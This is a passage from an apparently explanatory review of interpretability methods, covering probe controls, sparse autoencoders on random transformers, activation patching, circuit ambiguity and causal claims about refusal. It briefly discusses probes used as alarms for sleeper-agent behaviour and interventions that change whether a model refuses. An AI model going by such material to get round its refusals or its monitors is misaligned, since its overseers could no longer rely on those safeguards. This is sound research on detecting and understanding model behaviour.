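On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could memorise almost any tagging, so its accuracy on real parts of speech, though slightly higher, is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks better. Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second.

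This control detects memorisation of individual words, so it works better for properties of words than for properties of whole sentences. Even a highly selective probe supports only the claim that the information is present in the representation, as in the BERT example.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

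- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place;
- a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent input.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, a language model wrote an explanation from texts on which the latent was active. A language model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, using only the explanation, whether the marks were in the right places. The latent's score is the area under a ROC curve, which is the chance that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

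In the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction scores for the randomised versions also tended to be closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. For a subset of models, training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

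Individual latents help explain the scores. One latent from a fully randomised model activates on the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The automatic explanation misses this obvious pattern and instead describes nouns for people or entities with authority. Such a latent can arise in a random network because the network still receives the same vector whenever the token appears.

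Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3. In trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the randomised ones it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activity well.

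The paper concludes only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have learned anything extra from a trained transformer. It leaves open whether they have. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title puts the fault in the metrics instead. The paper suggests that random networks may score so well because text already has a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or because random layers add such structure themselves. Experiments on toy data gave some support to both explanations. The main results come from one family of models and one text dataset.

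The first version alarmed some readers. On LessWrong, someone started a thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, asking whether so many talented people could have been wrong. One commenter blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs and expected latents from random networks to look much worse on inspection. Another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, and that Anthropic had already run this control in 2023 on a one-layer model. The random version of that model had many single-token features, but the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. A third commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

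Heap and colleagues mostly agree with their critics. In the revised paper they accept that trained models have more abstract features, and the critics accept that average scores fail to show it. So papers that cite a high average as evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts now need the random comparison too.

### Randomising the SAE instead

It is also possible to keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with layers from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These are the scores for one type of SAE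 on layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing column shows how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. The editing column shows whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

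The abstract says that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, which overstates how well the baselines did. It compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, and as the table shows, no single baseline is best on all of them. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues report that fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by less than one would expect if the baselines had learned nothing.

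The baselines had learned something. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns when to use each direction. In the "near random start" version, the directions can also change, as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, enough to give a latent a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent could move a long way towards a real feature. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 cut the variance explained to 0.691, while the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681. This result is better evidence for the paper's point that these two measures barely depend on whether the directions were learned.

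The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so the right answer was known. When every feature was equally common, one standard SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data well while finding almost none of the features. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, and real ones probably aren't.

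Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of its metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one reliability check, and Chanin recommends against using them.

### A score of 91% for a much worse model

A comparison can also mislead because the baseline is too easy to beat. "Loss recovered" is a common score for SAEs. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue, and measure its loss on the next token. They then compare this with the loss after setting all the activations to zero. An example from an online discussion among researchers assumes a loss of 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE inserted and 13 with the residual stream zeroed. The score is

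$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

The 91% score overstates how much the SAE has kept. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so when it rises from 2 to 3, the typical probability drops from $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, to $e^{-3}$, or 5.0%. A separate and much weaker language model with a loss of 3 would also score 91%.

The score is high because zeroing the stream is very destructive. Choosing at random from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$, so a loss of 13 is worse than guessing. If the baseline were a crude model with a loss of 7, the same SAE would score $(7 - 3)/(7 - 2) = 80\%$. Heap and colleagues define their version the other way round, as the loss the SAE adds divided by the loss that zeroing adds, which here would be 1/11, or 9%.

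Reporting the three losses avoids most of this trouble, because readers can then calculate whichever ratio they prefer. Some researchers would rather ask how much less compute training a model with a loss of 3 would take. That is closer to what people want to know, but it requires a reliable curve relating compute to loss, which is often hard to get.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan contains many small volumes, and the researchers had tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 10,000 volumes at a 5% threshold would flag about 500 by chance alone. The study became a well-known argument for correcting such analyses.

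*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" to mean a full analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It argues that this can happen with saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery, and causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network. For most of these methods, it relies on earlier studies, including those of Adebayo and Heap. For circuits, it cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks.

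The paper's demonstration uses a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe does better than chance. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests, and says that the individual correlations would probably not survive it. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not with a random network.

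For those it proposes a formal test. The researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole procedure on $B$ randomised networks to get scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does at least as well as the trained one.

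The paper tries this on three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. The third task used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and its final layers clearly beat networks with randomised layers.

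The sentiment result does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in later layers, so a larger study might detect a difference. The paper also overstates its case in saying that no dead salmon can remain after full randomisation. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive up to one time in 20. Testing 12 independent layers would give a 46% chance of at least one false positive, so researchers who test every layer still need to correct for multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study.

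*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards false positives of this sort as a symptom of something deeper, which is that the data often do not single out one explanation. It suggests treating an explanation $e$ as a simplified model of the network, and judging it by its average error over a stated set of questions:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big].$$

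Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with its inputs, $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference. The researcher must also state which explanations are candidates. The task is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences such as a rotation of the coordinates.

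A small example shows how this can fail. A network receives $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. "The circuit is A", "the circuit is B" and "the circuit is A and B" all predict every output correctly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, while "the circuit is B" predicts 0. The same test on B rules out "the circuit is A". The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until such tests have been run.

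Under the proposal, authors should state what they are explaining and on which inputs, report how far the best explanation falls short, and give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and choices of analysis. They should also test the result against stated alternatives and specify the scope of the claim. They don't have to use the notation. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

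The paper argues that many improvements so far, such as limiting how flexible a probe is, were themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without statistical machinery. A realist might object that a network implements one particular algorithm regardless of the statistics, but researchers would still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals. A more troublesome weakness is that researchers can choose the questions and the candidate explanations to suit the one they favour. The framework can't prevent this, but it does require them to disclose the choice. The paper's new experiments also cover only correlations and probes, so it has not yet shown that the full procedure is workable for a large circuit.

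### When a random network is the wrong control

A network with random weights still carries information about its input. It turns each token of real text into a consistent vector and passes information along through residual connections. A word's identity is a good guide to its part of speech, so a probe can predict part of speech well from a random BERT's activations. This isn't a false positive, because the activations do contain that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the useful quantity in this case is how much the trained network adds to what the input already provides.

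How much meaningful structure SAEs extract from a random network also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted considerably more of it from trained chess models than from random ones, and suggest that concepts in text are often rare and tied to particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

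The right control therefore depends on the claim. In the geography experiment, the trained embeddings alone predicted places' coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Because the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the comparison isolated what the later layers contributed. If the embeddings had been randomised too, geography they already held would have been wrongly attributed to those layers. But keeping the trained embeddings would be too strict a control for a claim about what the whole model learned in training.

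Some controls cannot test certain claims. The dead-salmon paper lists random rotations of the activations among the controls that are easy to run. An ordinary linear probe can undo a rotation by rotating its weights, so its accuracy will stay the same whether or not the finding is real. Rotation does work well for testing a claim that one coordinate or neuron is special, because it mixes the coordinates together.

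A random network can also be too weak a baseline. Training changes the scale of a model's weights and activations as well as what they encode, so a method might separate trained from untrained networks by scale alone. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, the untrained models differed more from the trained ones than the noise models did, and the team suspects this is because the noise preserved the scale of the trained weights. Even when scale is matched, a better result on the trained network shows only that training made a difference, and the researcher may still have described that difference wrongly. For example, a latent labelled "honesty" could pass because it responds to a formal tone that the model learned to recognise. A partly trained checkpoint or a matched set of formal but dishonest texts would test that label more directly.

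For an alarm like the sleeper-agent detector, a comparison with a random network may not matter. If a probe on random activations separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones just as well, the alarm would still work on those prompts. The developer would learn that the alarm detects something in the text, and that a classifier reading the prompt directly might work without access to the model.

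## Experiments that intervene on the network and still mislead

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that training made a difference, but not what that difference does. The standard advice for finding that out is to intervene on the network by changing part of it and checking whether the output changes. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researcher knows that the change caused the effect. It is harder to tell whether the network ordinarily produces the behaviour through the same mechanism.

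### What a patching score measures

In activation patching, researchers usually call the prompt that supplies the activation "clean" and the one that receives it "corrupted". For a patch to one component, $k$, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score as

$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big),$$

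where $M$ is the model, $M^{(k)}$ is the patched model and $F$ is a measure of the output. Suppose $F$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It is 4 on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and −4 on "The Colosseum is in". If patching one MLP raises $F$ on the Colosseum prompt from −4 to 2, the score is 6. That is 75% of the gap between the two prompts, and the model now prefers "Paris" by about 7 to 1.

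The result can depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose that components A and B each carry the fact, and the model answers "Paris" if either of them does. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run is enough to produce "Paris", so the patch closes 100% of the gap. Copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because B still carries the fact. If the model needed both components, the results would be reversed. A paper that reports only one of these patches could describe A as the whole mechanism or as no part of it.

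The choice of $F$ matters too. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components rank highest. If there are only two possible answers, raising $F$ from −4 to −2 adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of "Paris", while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46. Using probabilities therefore gives higher scores to components that act when the model is nearly undecided. Lan and colleagues also warn that some ways of corrupting a prompt push activations outside their normal range and can give components misleadingly high scores.

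### The circuit for indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model prefers the indirect object to the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, and its logit is 3.56 higher on average.

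They used a variant called path patching, which replaces what one head sends to a chosen later component and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name. Working backwards from the logits, they found three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred and record where.
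2. "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately. When they gave a name mover the residual stream from a name's position, that name was among the five tokens it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two that make the right answer less likely. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the logit difference changed by only 0.46, so they attribute 87% of the model's performance to the circuit.

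If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, as the account claims, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

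This is a much fuller account than a list of components with high patching scores, but it has gaps. A smaller circuit, which left out the heads that make the right answer less likely and some others, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. By that measure alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, though it omits heads that affect the output.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed heads at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst sets of heads, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The study also did not explain the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do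 the task.

### Components that take over

Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once to see whether they had missed any heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They found that other heads had begun to copy the name, and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Someone relying on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

A component's direct effect is what its own output contributes to the logits while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect also includes how later components respond to its removal. For example, a head might add 3 to the correct token's logit, and removing it might cause a later head to add 2 more than before. The first head's direct effect is then 3, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1.

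McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which ordinarily lower the logit of the model's favoured token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

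Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so that cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would favor networks that can compensate.

Some of the repair needs no backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies the final normalisation step as one source. Suppose the last residual stream is (6, 8) and the first coordinate determines the right answer's logit. Normalisation divides that coordinate by the stream's length, 10, which gives 0.6. Ablating a head that contributed (3, 4) leaves (3, 4), which has length 5 and again gives 0.6. Removing the head has no effect on the logit, although the head supplied half of the stream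 and no other component changed. Real cases are less extreme, because a head's contribution rarely points in the same direction as the rest of the stream.

A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Also measuring the direct effect helps with components that write to the output, but it misses those that work only through later heads, such as the S-inhibition heads.

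### Patching along a direction the network does not use

Backup components can make an intervention miss a part that matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the opposite mistake, in which an intervention has the intended effect by acting on a part that the network was not using.

It arises when researchers patch a single direction of an activation instead of the whole. They do this because a feature may lie along a direction that involves many neurons. If $h$ is the activation in the current run, $h'$ is the one from the other run and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

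$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises $v$ until the patch changes the output as desired. For the patch to work, the activation must differ along $v$ between the two prompts, and a change along $v$ must be able to affect the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The activation along the *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The activation along the *dormant* direction could affect the output but is the same on both prompts.

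Their example is a network that copies a number. Given an input $x$, it computes three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The input reaches the output through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ is disconnected, because its output weight is zero, and $h_2$ is dormant, because it is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$:

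1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along $v$ they measure $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$ that comes entirely from $h_1$.
2. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched hidden values are (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

This is the output for an input of 5, so a researcher might conclude that the network carries its input along $v$. But $h_3$, which carries the input in an ordinary run, still holds 1. The patch changed the output by using the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, and patching either one alone would have left the output at 1.

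Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The name movers depend on information about whether the repeated name came first or second, which S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 supply. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names and sentence patterns. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and a negative figure means that the logit difference in favor of the right name grew.

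| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, a single direction had a large effect although patching the whole activation did not, and most of the effect vanished without the disconnected part. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. An MLP has plenty of room for disconnected directions: in GPT-2 Small it turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. (No direction in the residual stream is completely disconnected, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers ignore when deciding where to attend.)

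They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. This null control undermines the claim that the trained MLP had learned to represent name position.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard the results as facts about distributed representations. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good explanation will usually have a disconnected part.

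Their main argument uses the copying network. The direction of $h_3$, (0, 0, 1), is obviously the right one, but part of it also has no effect on the output. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The right direction would therefore count as an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' own test.

The output of 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a length of one, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. The test still can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one here, because the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and both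 vectors reduce to that direction once their disconnected parts are removed. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, though the model's answer stays the same. But GPT-2 Small starts far from even odds. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and losing 46.7% of that difference would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also argue that several components share this task, so one component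 can matter without changing the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce one particular answer.

The two teams still disagree about which units of a network to treat as real. Both accept that rotating the copying network's hidden layer turns the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ into an ordinary way to copy the input, so calling the mixture an illusion requires treating some units as the real ones. Makelov and colleagues treat attention heads and MLPs as real units because these components tend to do different jobs. Someone who rejects that assumption could say that the layer 8 MLP contains two subspaces for name position whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov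 and colleagues find this unlikely. By their argument, such subspaces should exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they doubt that all those MLPs take part.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the debate is resolved once researchers say what an explanation is for, but that settles only part of it. The MLP direction gives some control over the output, which may be enough for steering the model. It is not enough to show that the MLP carries name position in ordinary runs, and the random-weight result is strong evidence against that claim. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, since every update at a token position passes through it, and then checking which components write to and read from those directions. *Position*, the call for authors to disclose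 their causal assumptions, names the assumption at risk "pathway exclusivity".

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

ROME, an editing method, was built on the idea that if patching shows where a model stores a fact, that is the place to edit it. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that, for instance, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its developers chose the layer with the help of causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the vectors for the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the clean activations at a few layers.

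For example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and 0.001 after the noise. If restoring some MLP layers raised this to 0.5, the tracing effect would be

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 54\%.$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fact's tracing effect predicts where an edit will succeed. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

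Nearly every ROME edit worked, so there was little variation to explain and the low correlation is unsurprising. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Far more variation was left to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

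Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing shows where the model carries the information during a run, while someone editing the model needs to know where a change would best alter the output. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but that only some happen to do so.

The subspace illusion offers a more specific explanation. A ROME edit adds a "rank-one" term to the matrix. This term measures the activation along one direction and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, much like a patch along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, they could closely imitate ROME's edits with an intervention of this kind. The imitations lost almost all their effect without the disconnected part. An edit can therefore work by opening a new route to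 the output. That is legitimate when the goal is to change the model, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence that the layer held the fact. Hase and colleagues list many earlier studies that used edits to confirm where something was located in a model. Their own experiments cover only simple facts in short English prompts, on two models that are small by current standards.

### Many explanations that fit

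Each intervention so far had a particular flaw that further tests could expose. Méloux and colleagues asked whether, even if every test went perfectly, only one explanation would remain. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first and not the second" or "the second and not the first". The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, "at least one" is true, while both checks in the second algorithm are false.

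The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement their steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings to neurons. Interventions alone could not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

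As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The count treats two circuits as different even if they differ by one neuron, which most researchers would consider a minor disagreement. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers, so they don't know whether the whole network has any valid circuit. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain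 why. That seems fair, but the figures from toy networks don't show how many substantially different alternatives there are to a circuit like the one for indirect objects.

Lan and colleagues cite a related criticism by Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that causal abstraction is too permissive to be informative unless researchers limit the mapping between the algorithm and the network. A sufficiently flexible mapping can itself perform the computation that the researcher then attributes to the network, much as some probes can memorise their labels.

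Lan and colleagues describe a dispute in published research over how neural networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as performing one rotation after another. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism, though both papers passed peer review and seemed credible. A third paper, by a different Wu and colleagues (2025), combined the two accounts in one framework and found each partly correct. The earlier results had not been comparable because the two teams used different experimental methods.

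### Pearl's levels of evidence

Joshi and colleagues offer a way to state what an intervention has established. Their paper, *Position*, has the subtitle "Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise", and it sorts claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Their main example is a model that refuses some requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
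|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. |
| Intervention | Does setting these activations to new values change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the conditions tested. |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this run. |

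If $h$ stands for the activations and $y$ for whether the model refuses, an association means that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. An intervention compares $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to $\tilde h$ instead of waiting for them to occur. An association does not justify the claim that changing the activations would change whether the model refuses. Even a successful intervention does not justify the claim that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

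Ablating a circuit gives interventional evidence, but researchers often then call the circuit a key mediator of the behaviour, which Joshi and colleagues class as a counterfactual claim.

Evidence at the right level may still not be enough, because several explanations can fit all of it. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of explanations an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The XOR explanations that passed the same tests form an equivalence class.

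The top level of the hierarchy, counterfactuals, fits neural networks less neatly. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is a problem in medicine because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. But a researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, changing one activation the second time, and comparing the runs directly tests a counterfactual claim about that specific change. McGrath and colleagues point out that the researcher also knows every parameter and can intervene as often as needed.

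Claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher would have to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm. DAS might find a direction that makes the model refuse, but that direction could be like the one in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, which changes the output without carrying the information in ordinary runs.

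## Explanations retested on more and different inputs

Even a well-controlled intervention supports a claim only about inputs like those tested. Authors choose which inputs to test and which results to report, so a set of examples can mislead readers even when every example is genuine.

### One neuron, four datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what individual neurons in BERT represent. They took the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a special token at the start of each sentence, and treated each of its 768 coordinates as a neuron. For each neuron they studied, they ranked the sentences in a dataset by how strongly they activated it and read the top ten.

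Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a neat explanation and no reason to doubt it.

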